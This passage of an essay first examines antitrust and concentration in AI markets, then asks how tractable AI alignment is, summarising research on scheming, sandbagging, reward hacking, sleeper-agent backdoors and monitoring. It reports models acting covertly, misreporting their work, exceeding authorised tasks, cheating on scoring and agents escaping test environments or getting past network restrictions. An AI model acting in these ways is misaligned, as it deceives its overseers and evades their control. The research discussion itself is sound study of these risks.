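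Companies can also gain influence over another layer of the AI market without buying a company in it. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. In return they received rights to a share of revenue or profits and, in some cases, a say in the developers' decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to switch providers, leave less computing power for other developers and give the investor sensitive technical information. The staff did not decide whether any of the deals broke the law.

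British regulators had similar worries but found that merger law gave them little basis to act. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes how the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies. But in March 2025 the CMA closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI because Microsoft did not control OpenAI, so there was no merger to review. The European Commission had reached much the same conclusion in 2024.

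Britain and the European Union have since relied more on rules that apply before anyone proves a monopoly case. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google's search business "strategic market status", which covers its AI-generated summaries and lets the regulator impose conduct requirements directly. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets standing duties for large platforms. The Commission used it in April 2025 to fine Meta €200 million over how the company combined users' data. In November 2025 the Commission began examining whether the act should also cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

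Nvidia has attracted inquiries from American, British, EU and French authorities, among others. French officials raided its offices in September 2023. Kirkwood wrote at the end of 2025 that these efforts had largely stalled, partly because the same governments wanted Nvidia's chips for their own AI projects. In the United States the Justice Department's investigation has continued under two presidents. Investigators have looked into whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*

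The department is now also asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Officials want to know whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources and carried by NDTV as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud companies and expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. Nobody has sued to stop it, and such questions are routine in a merger review.

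Blocking a deal is much easier than undoing it later. The FTC sued to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. A similar challenge to Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 might have spared the FTC its later case against Meta, although Instagram was then a small company and it would have been hard to prove what it would become. AI companies can avoid the usual review by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff, as Nvidia did with the chip company Groq. Such deals often fall outside the American rules that require companies to report mergers in advance, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Update Q2 2025*.

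### Slow courts and costly computing

The Google search case gives good support to the objection that antitrust is too slow, because generative AI changed the market between the complaint and the remedy. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* goes further, crediting AI, not the courts, with reviving competition in search. Sharma doubts this competition will last, because OpenAI and Anthropic have neither Google's web index nor its place on nearly every phone. If he is right, the lawsuit still matters, but its remedies have to start working soon.

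A pending case can also change a company's behavior. The Department of Justice (2026) says that Google's executives kept offering new concessions while testifying in the advertising case, and that the company offered more after the trial, including a promise that its advertising tool would not bid in a discriminatory way. The department is describing its own success, but Brinkema's order includes many measures that both sides had proposed. Some authorities can also order changes long before a final ruling. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, weeks before those terms were due to take full effect.

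Faster courts wouldn't remove the cost advantage of size. Training a model costs about the same however many people use it, so the cost per user is:

training cost / number of users + cost of serving one user

If a hypothetical model cost $1 billion a year to develop and $50 a year per user to run, a company with 100 million users would spend $60 per user. If a court split that company into two, each with 50 million users and its own model to develop, each would spend $70 per user. A newcomer with 5 million users would spend $250. Customers could still gain from the split if the single company had been charging $100 and competition brought the price down to $80. But the newcomer would still have much higher costs per user, and an order to share data would not cover the cost of its chips.

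Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe fierce competition among model developers so far, alongside economies of scale that could concentrate the market later. A company that came to dominate only because of such costs might break no law at all. Antitrust can stop a cloud company from denying computing power to a rival in order to protect a monopoly, but it can't make computing cheap. It therefore addresses only part of the problem of concentration, and the size of that part is unknown. (How far more competition between AI developers would be desirable, given that it might make it harder for them to coordinate on safety, is a separate matter.)

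It is also unclear how much more of that part of the problem extra money would solve. More economists and engineers would help the agencies review mergers, and they might have shortened the year-long delay over Google's data. But the government lost its bids for breakups because both Google judges held that the evidence fell short of the legal test, not for lack of staff. Mehta wrote that judges should be humble about redesigning markets because they "are neither economic nor industry experts" (quoted in Rinehart 2025, *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements*).

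Congress could change the test or replace it. One bill would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products in certain ways, and another would have barred them from owning certain businesses that use their platforms. Neither became law. The appeals court's ruling may affect what antitrust can achieve against AI companies more than any budget increase would. If the court requires weaker proof of a link between unlawful conduct and monopoly, the government will win breakups more easily in later cases. If it accepts Google's argument that the default contracts were ordinary competition, AI companies will be freer to pay for similar default placement for their chatbots.

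## What current methods measurably reduce in misaligned AI

The argument from tractability assumes that no one knows how to reduce the risk of misalignment. People who say this could mean any of three claims:

1. Nobody can reduce misaligned behavior in today's models.
2. Methods that work on today's models will fail on much more capable ones.
3. Better results in tests do not show that a catastrophe has become less likely.

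Experiments have shown that the first claim is false. A critic can drop that claim and still defend the premise, because the ranking concerns catastrophic misalignment, and today's models have not caused a catastrophe. The premise then depends on the claims about more capable models and about what tests can show.

### Training models not to act covertly

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it with examples and rewards to follow instructions, tell the truth and refuse harmful requests. Most attempts to reduce misaligned behavior change this later training.

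In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The paper reports an experiment on scheming, in which a system pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge of it. Because hidden aims are hard to observe, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

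Researchers tested o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 26 sets of tests covering more than 180 simulated situations. On average, it acted covertly 13 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the model a short list of principles, including a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and trained it to reason about them before acting. The rate of covert action fell to 0.4 percent. For o4-mini, a smaller model, it fell from 8.7 to 0.3 percent. The test situations were very different from the training situations, so the models can't simply have memorized the right answers.

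The main reason to doubt the improvement is that models often recognize a test and mention it in their written reasoning. The researchers found causal evidence that a model acts covertly less often when it thinks it is being tested, and they couldn't rule out that this explains part of the improvement.

Better test recognition probably doesn't explain the whole drop in o3's covert actions. Suppose the training had only taught o3 to recognize tests, so that it never acted covertly in tests it recognized but still did so in 13 percent of the others. It would then have to recognize about 97 percent of the tests to bring the overall rate down to 0.4 percent. This is possible, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, but it is a strong assumption.

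The researchers also trained a model to have a hidden goal before giving it the anti-scheming training. The training removed many of its covert actions but not all, and further attempts to provoke misbehavior still succeeded.

Data from ordinary use avoid some of the problems with tests, because models have less reason to suspect a test when users bring them real tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1 percent of the model's reasoning responses were deceptive in a sample of conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, compared with 4.8 percent for o3. But the two models differ in many ways besides their alignment training, and OpenAI did the evaluation itself.

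### Ten failures and an automated search for fixes

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, where two of the three authors work. For each kind of misbehavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small, freely available model with it, and submitted the result to a separate program for scoring. They could see each other's results but not the test questions, and they could not train the model to copy a stronger one.

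The ten failures were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- compliance with harmful requests that a user has disguised
- obedience to instructions hidden in a document or tool output
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source does not support
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
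- concealment of uncertainty

Social bias is a surprising example of misalignment, because the argument from tractability counts discrimination as a present harm. A company that trains its model to stop treating people differently by race reduces both discrimination and misalignment. Deception, power seeking and reward hacking are closer to what people fear from a catastrophically misaligned system.

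The researchers scored a method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score it closed on each test:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.70 on a test with a maximum score of 1 closes half the gap to a perfect score. If it improves from 0.80 to 0.85 on a second test, it closes a quarter of the gap there. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions, which in this example is √(0.5 × 0.25), or about 0.35. A method that leaves even one test unimproved scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by improving only some of them.

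For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test that the agents had no information about. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an automated auditing tool that simulates conversations meant to draw out bad behavior, and found improvement for almost every failure. When agents optimized for only one test, the gains did not carry over to other tests, so a good score on a single test can be almost no evidence of better behavior.

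The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In sycophancy runs comparing versions of the setup, the complete system closed 23.3 percent of the gap in one comparison and 29.4 percent in another. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but they did not test other abilities. They also did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models usually go through.

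For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on the model's abilities.

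The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and was probably partly due to luck. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better with more time and resources.

The costs may matter more for tractability than who won. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus training compute, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. Extra money seems to buy progress quite cheaply on failures that researchers can already measure, but nobody knows what share of the whole problem those failures make up.

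The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but a few tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, though a system that tried harder to avoid detection might have been more successful.

Alignment training is therefore a known remedy in the same sense as civil-rights law. Its record is better than the record of New York's hiring audits in one respect, because researchers have measured the behavior before and after training. Raji and Buolamwini's retest of facial analysis products provided the same kind of evidence.

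### Larger and more capable models

Chen and colleagues also applied their methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the unseen tests held for all ten failures. They trained each larger model with the method from scratch, so the result shows that the method still works at a larger size, but not that a small model's good behavior would survive if the model became more capable. The larger models were still modest in size. For deception, the model grew from roughly 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to about 9 billion. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

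One trial came closer to the case people worry about, in which developers have to align a system more capable than any they already trust. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

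The result is impressive for so little data, but the weaker model was almost as capable as the stronger one, with scores of 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The agents had also used Petri to choose between solutions, so a good Petri score is weaker evidence here than in the main experiment, where Petri served as an independent check.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is counterevidence. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behavior than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*,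 it was better at finishing complex tasks, and OpenAI plans to investigate why its behavior got worse.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar trend when it tested an earlier model in the series, GPT-6 Astra, on simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. The model completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on fewer tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and that awareness of the simulation may have influenced the model.

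These percentages depend on both willingness and skill. A weaker model that tries to attack and fails would not be counted, so some of the rise may come from greater ability. But skill can't explain why Astra sometimes attacked targets after the instructions had put them off limits, or why it sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway.

OpenAI may have known how to prevent this behavior. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off", and told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A developer could easily produce a model that stops and asks permission at every step, but few customers would want it. OpenAI struggled to reduce the misbehavior without making the model too much less useful. Regulators face a similar problem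 when they want to make hiring software fairer without making it useless to employers.

An older experiment shows that alignment training can fail even when cost is no obstacle. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared. One model wrote secure computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 but inserted flaws when they gave it as 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on examples meant to provoke the misbehavior sometimes taught the models to recognize the cue more precisely, which made the problem harder to detect.

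The researchers themselves put the hidden behavior into the models, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce it. The methods they tested also predate the anti-scheming training, which did remove many covert actions from a model with a hidden goal. But the experiment does show that a model can pass safety training while keeping a dangerous behavior, and that making the model larger does not automatically help.

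Some researchers expected alignment to get harder as models improved. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author argued that dishonesty and power seeking may become more viable strategies for models that are better at them. GPT-6.1 Astra roughly fits their prediction, though one model can't establish a trend, and other developers' models may not follow the same pattern.

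Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more hopeful. He criticized the classic arguments for AI risk in an interview that 80,000 Hours released in July 2020, then answered readers' questions online in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*. There he argued that a system's goals and abilities develop together, so its developers have time to notice a problem. For example, someone who trained a household robot only to minimize dust would see the mistake before the robot could open a door, and long before it could take over the world. He also thought companies would have strong commercial reasons to work out alignment methods, because many useful products would be impossible without them.

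OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits this account quite well, since the company found the problem and withheld the model. Other events of 2026 fit it less well. That summer, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's systems, in an incident involving more than 1,000 agents. OpenAI has also disclosed that its systems interacted inappropriately with American and Australian government websites. In another case, OpenAI paused some of its work after an agent got past the company's network restrictions. The evaluation and training cases show that a model can cause trouble outside the company before anyone has decided whether to release it, so a developer may have less time to notice a problem than Garfinkel hoped.

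Nobody has tested alignment methods on systems far more capable than today's, so any claim that they will work or fail on such systems is a forecast. The evidence does rule out the idea that, without special effort from developers, alignment reliably improves as models become more capable.

### Test results and the risk of catastrophe

A low rate of misbehavior may not be low enough. If a system faced a million situations like those in the anti-scheming tests, a rate of 0.4 percent would mean 4,000 covert actions, down from 130,000. That is a great improvement if each action does a little damage, as with a chatbot that lies about having finished a task. If a single action could be catastrophic, 4,000 is still far too many. (The tests deliberately put models in tempting situations, so the rate in everyday use should be lower.)

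Very low rates are also hard to demonstrate. If a model passes a series of independent tests without a single failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly:

3 / number of tests

After 3,000 tests with no misbehavior, the true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as one in a thousand. To show that it is below one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million such tests. Those tests would also have to resemble the situations that matter, which the method cannot ensure for catastrophes. Nobody can safely give a system real control of a power grid to see whether it would abuse that control, and a capable system may be able to tell a simulated grid from a real one.

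Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may have no test because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, and yet become dangerous in a more capable model. Without a test, their agents would have nothing to work toward. Other failures might appear only after days of continuous work, so each trial would take days instead of minutes. The researchers worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

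AI systems could take over much of this research, but their mistakes might be hard to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. A scheming system might sabotage the work, or the researchers might fail to find a solution and know it. The paper's greater concern is that, even without sabotage, the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that is not aligned. The paper treats this as a real danger because alignment includes many vague questions whose answers people can't reliably judge.

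Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly to avoid this problem, since they could use fixed tests to decide whether a method worked. We can therefore infer little about the vaguer questions from their success. If those questions matter most for catastrophic risk, even very easy progress on the measurable failures would leave most of that risk in place.

It is fair to conclude that no experiment has shown a lower risk of catastrophe, but current methods could reduce that risk without an experiment showing it. Training that removes most covert behavior in hundreds of varied situations probably makes some dangerous outcomes less likely, though nobody can say by how much. It could also increase the risk if systems learned to hide their remaining misbehavior, or if a developer relied on good scores to release a system it would otherwise have held back. How to value work with such uncertain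 effects is a separate question.

Critics who demand proof that current methods lower the risk of catastrophe should apply the same standard to present harms. Nobody has measured how much discrimination New York's hiring audits prevent, either. Researchers could measure that with better data, for example by tracking the hiring rates of different groups over several years, but they can't track the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened and might happen only once.

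### How tractable researchers think alignment is

Without direct measurements, expert opinion can provide a rough guide. The most detailed survey on this question is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, ran between December 2024 and March 2025. Specialists rated 105 technical research areas on importance and tractability. An area counted as tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and rated only areas they knew.

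Of the 53 people who took part, 52 found at least one area that was both important and tractable. Their ratings varied a good deal between areas relevant to misalignment:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Tractability ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for deception, scheming and related traits | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Controls on models that developers do not trust | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
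| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Checking and applying methods for reading a model's internals | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7 |
| Understanding how models reason and where they fail | 5.00 | 3.50 | 4 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Building trustworthy strong systems with the help of weaker ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |

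The experts were most confident that funding would help with finding and containing misbehavior. They were less confident about funding work to understand models in depth or to align systems that people can't easily supervise, though most average ratings in these areas were still slightly above neutral. Progress in these areas would do the most to answer doubts about much more capable models.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge serious weaknesses in their survey. Only about a tenth of the 515 people they invited took part, and some averages depend on three or four answers. They recruited mainly people who had published in these areas, and few people consider their own field a poor use of money. A specialist who rated several areas also needed to be optimistic about only one to be counted among the 52.

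The survey also defines tractability differently from the ranking formula. Its definition is based on what a fixed sum would do for a research area, so a neglected field could score well partly because its budget is small. Hendrycks and his co-author did something similar when they rated work on making models averse to power. They gave it two dots for tractability, partly because so few people had tried it that easy results were still available, and a full three dots for neglect. For tractability, they also gave two dots each to work on honesty and on moral decision-making, but only one to automating moral philosophy.

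AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran a much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). Of those who answered a question about a version of the alignment problem, 57 percent said it was harder than other problems in AI, including 21 percent who said it was much harder. Most also thought it was an important problem, but they did not generally think that work on it was more valuable than work on other AI problems. The answers are now three years old, and the respondents had not seen any of the experiments described above. A very hard problem can also be tractable, since people can still make good early progress on it.

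Specialists in alignment disagree more sharply. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has argued since 2022 that people only need to align a system well enough for it to help align its successors, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. He summed up his view in the title of an early 2026 essay, *Alignment Is Not Solved But It Increasingly Looks Solvable*. The experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 is a small test of his plan. The main threat to the plan is probably the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

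Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect such plans to fail. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without understanding how they work internally, and so can't choose their goals. They add that developers can only test a system before it is powerful enough to overpower people, and that nobody could correct a mistake after that point. On their view, good results on current models are therefore weak evidence about superintelligence. They nearly share the critics' premise that nobody knows how to reduce the risk through alignment research, but they conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence, rather than give priority to other problems.

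Asked in the same online discussion what his skepticism implied for priorities, Garfinkel said that alignment was probably more tractable than "instability" and "bad attractor states", meaning harmful conditions that a society drifts into and can't easily leave. He reasoned that if enough researchers worked hard on the technical problems of alignment, "there's probably some amount of research effort that would be enough". For some structural risks, by contrast, the only protection might be international institutions far stronger than any that have ever existed, and perhaps no amount of research could bring them about.

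Garfinkel's comparison counts against the argument from tractability but does not refute it. He was talking about threats to humanity's long-term future, not about biased hiring software or monopolies, which existing institutions already handle. He also allowed that alignment might need a very large amount of research. If it needed a thousand times what anyone now spends, the problem would be solvable in principle, but a ten percent increase in funding would achieve almost nothing. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century between 0.1 and 1 percent, and thought the problem was probably solvable and still worth a great deal of work.

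## Valuing research when the difficulty is unknown

Nobody knows how much effort alignment needs. It might take twice the total effort so far or a thousand times as much, and possibly no amount would be enough. Suppose the effort needed is between one and a thousand times the total so far, and each doubling in that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Adding ten percent to the total so far would then have about a 1.4 percent chance of solving the problem, which may be well worth the effort if the problem is important enough.

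### Unsolved and unsolvable

Tractability depends on what people would learn from more work, so the premise that no one currently knows how to reduce the risk of misalignment doesn't show that the problem is intractable. Every research problem starts with nobody knowing the answer. Showing that no answer exists takes a separate discovery, such as the laws of thermodynamics, which rule out perpetual motion machines.

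A mathematical problem can go a decade without progress and still have a cheap solution. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model to work on ten problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company claims to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution. Willison notes that it did not say how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without success, so these cases don't show how often a long-open problem turns out to be easy.

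Some problems also stay open because hardly anyone tries to solve them. According to Quanta Magazine, when the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting questions left by Paul Erdős, he wondered if modern techniques could solve many of the more obscure ones and leave a core of interesting problems.

### A model of unknown difficulty

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate the chance of success on problems of unknown difficulty. His examples included fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics, machine superintelligence, and a concrete written description of human values. He contrasted them with giving every child a laptop, which is hard but has a cost that a planner could estimate fairly well.

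In his model every problem has a difficulty, D. Spending D solves the problem completely, and spending any less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D in advance, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt assumes that it lies between x, the smallest amount that could plausibly be enough, and y, the largest. Between these limits D is log-uniform, which means that it is equally likely to fall within any doubling of the amount. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then:

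ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a solution could cost anything from $1 million to $1 trillion, and each of the six tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to contain the true cost. Spending $1 billion covers three of the steps, which gives a 50 percent chance of success. Each doubling of total spending adds about 5 percentage points, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 billion to $200 billion. Expected returns are therefore logarithmic, even though the problem ends up either solved or unsolved.

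If people have spent z without success, D must be larger than z. The remaining range runs from z to y, and its length on the logarithmic scale is ln(y/z). The next unit of spending covers the small strip from z to z + 1, whose length on the same scale is about 1/z. Dividing the strip by the remaining range gives the chance that the next unit solves the problem:

1 / (z ln(y/z))

In the example, after $1 billion has been spent without success, the next doubling has a 10 percent chance of solving the problem, up from 5 percent at the start, because half of the range has been ruled out. But that doubling costs another $1 billion. The next $1 million has a 0.014 percent chance of solving the problem, compared with about 0.8 percent when total spending stood at $10 million.

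Cotton-Barratt expects people's actual uncertainty to form a smooth hump rather than an exactly flat line between two limits, though the flat line matches the hump to within about a factor of two over the central range. He also considers a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail and no upper limit. The chance of success from the next unit is then α/z, where the constant α depends on how thick the tail is. Both versions contain 1/z, so what each extra unit achieves falls rapidly in either case.

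The approximation fails if part of the work has a large, predictable cost. If aligning an advanced AI system required an unknown discovery and then $10 billion of routine testing, spending the first $1 billion would have no chance of solving the problem.

Cotton-Barratt also expects roughly logarithmic returns from a whole research field, this time in actual results. Suppose a field's problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with a similar number in each tenfold range, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. Solving all the problems that cost around $10 million each then takes ten times as much money as solving all those that cost around $1 million each, but yields roughly the same benefit. The pattern doesn't hold near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Alignment would be such a case if safety from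 a superintelligence depended on one hard discovery.

### The value of an extra dollar

To turn a chance of success into a value, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a solution, such as a working fusion reactor, brings a benefit B every year once it arrives. If the world spends R dollars a year on the research, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year, which would be worth B/R if the solution were about to arrive.

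He then makes two adjustments. The solution may never arrive, so he multiplies by p, the chance of success before total spending reaches y. It may also arrive much later, when annual spending has grown and a dollar saves less time. If spending grows at a steady rate, this divides the value by about ln(y/z). The result is:

value per extra dollar = pB / (R ln(y/z))

For fusion, he guesses that B is $1,000 billion a year and R is $5 billion a year. An extra dollar would then bring fusion forward by about six thousandths of a second, which is worth $200. He puts the chance of success at 50 percent by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. Multiplying $200 by 0.5 and dividing by ln(100), or 4.6, gives an expected benefit of about $22 for the extra dollar. He describes the calculation as rough and says it needs better-researched numbers.

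Changing p and y/z in the fusion example gives these values per extra dollar:

| Chance of success (p) | y/z = 10 | y/z = 100 | y/z = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $43 | $22 | $7.20 |
| 1% | $0.87 | $0.43 | $0.14 |

Raising y/z from 10 to 1,000,000 allows for the problem taking 100,000 times as much work as the previous worst case, but lowers the value only sixfold. Cutting p from 50 percent to 1 percent lowers it fiftyfold. The value therefore depends much less on how hard the problem might be than on whether people can solve it at all.

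The formula has the same three parts as the comparison of importance, tractability and neglectedness, with p/ln(y/z) as tractability. Cotton-Barratt did not set out to reproduce that comparison, and he takes the match as some evidence that it is sound. He adds a correction for problems that people may solve eventually but not soon, such as sending humans to other stars. The next dollar spent on such a problem has almost no chance of solving it, even if p is high.

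To show that misalignment is highly intractable, a critic has to argue that a solution probably doesn't exist or that it is out of reach for now. No one currently knows how to solve the problem, but that doesn't establish either claim.

### How much tractability can vary

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa (2022) uses logarithmic returns to argue that tractability rarely decides a comparison. He imagines someone who accepts that one cause is 300 times larger than another but replies that the larger one might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks this is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

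Kwa starts with a typical problem, where doubling the resources has a 10 percent chance of success. If a problem were ten times less tractable, a doubling would have a 1 percent chance, and it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach 10 percent. He thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. He would expect 1,000 times the resources to give much better than a 10 percent chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the typical one, a single doubling would more or less solve it, and important problems like that are rare. For most problems, a doubling therefore has between a 1 and 100 percent chance of success.

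The low end of Kwa's range is a 1 percent chance of success per doubling. In Cotton-Barratt's model, if success is certain by the upper limit, this means that D could lie anywhere within 100 doublings, a factor of about 10³⁰. Nobody is that uncertain about the size of a research budget, so anyone who puts a problem at 1 percent or less must doubt that a solution exists, or that people could find one yet. The catastrophe in the earlier worked example, at 0.5 percent per doubling, was below Kwa's range and still ranked above the present harm.

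As a commenter under Kwa's essay pointed out, logarithmic returns are a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem. Someone who understands its structure can make a better estimate. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't have gotten a vaccine to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

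That caution applies to present harms too. Kwa gives the example of a pile of trash in a backyard, where the cost of removal is roughly proportional to the amount removed. Enforcing an existing law may be more like hauling trash than research, since a second inspector may find nearly as many violations as the first. A critic can then estimate what another inspector would achieve without assuming logarithmic returns. A high enough estimate could mean that tractability differs by more than a factor of 100, but nobody has such an estimate for biased hiring tools.

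### Where misalignment might be an exception

Kwa gives three reasons why a problem might fall far below his range: its returns are far from logarithmic, it has no possible solution, or no one has a plan of attack.

Returns to misalignment research might not be logarithmic. If the most useful experiments need AI systems that don't exist yet, doubling the budget this year would achieve less than doubling it once those systems exist. But the arrival of cheap automated researchers could make the next doubling unusually productive.

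No one has shown that alignment is impossible. Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no procedure can decide, for every possible computer program, whether it has a given behavior, so there can be no universal test for alignment. But developers only need to build a particular system whose behavior they can predict, and engineers already do this for some small programs. It is much harder with a large AI model, because its behavior comes from training and no one writes it line by line.

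The lack of a plan is the most serious of these possibilities. Kwa draws on the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. A researcher who wanted to work on teleportation might do best to study some other part of physics and hope that it proved useful. One reader of Kwa's essay recalled in the discussion that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, had said of AI risk that "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem".

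Unlike with teleportation, researchers can try an alignment method on an existing model, see where it fails and improve it. Leike has also proposed a plan, which may or may not work, to use each generation of AI to help align the next. Misalignment therefore resembles teleportation only if success with current models reveals very little about a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares largely believe. Many critics who call misalignment intractable also consider a superintelligence far-fetched, so they would need a different reason to believe that there is no plan.

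### What failed attempts show

Some readers of Kwa's essay objected that time spent without success is evidence that a problem is intractable. One of them estimated that 20 researchers working half time for five years had put 100,000 hours into technical alignment without agreeing on a solution. The same reader estimated that a very tough research question in mathematics takes about 20,000 hours.

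Cotton-Barratt's model partly accounts for failure, because it rules out every value of D below the amount already spent. But the basic version assumes that a solution exists. Suppose instead that the problem has an even chance of being impossible, and that otherwise D lies between $1 million and $1 trillion as before. After $1 billion has been spent without success, the chance that a solution exists drops from 50 to 33 percent.

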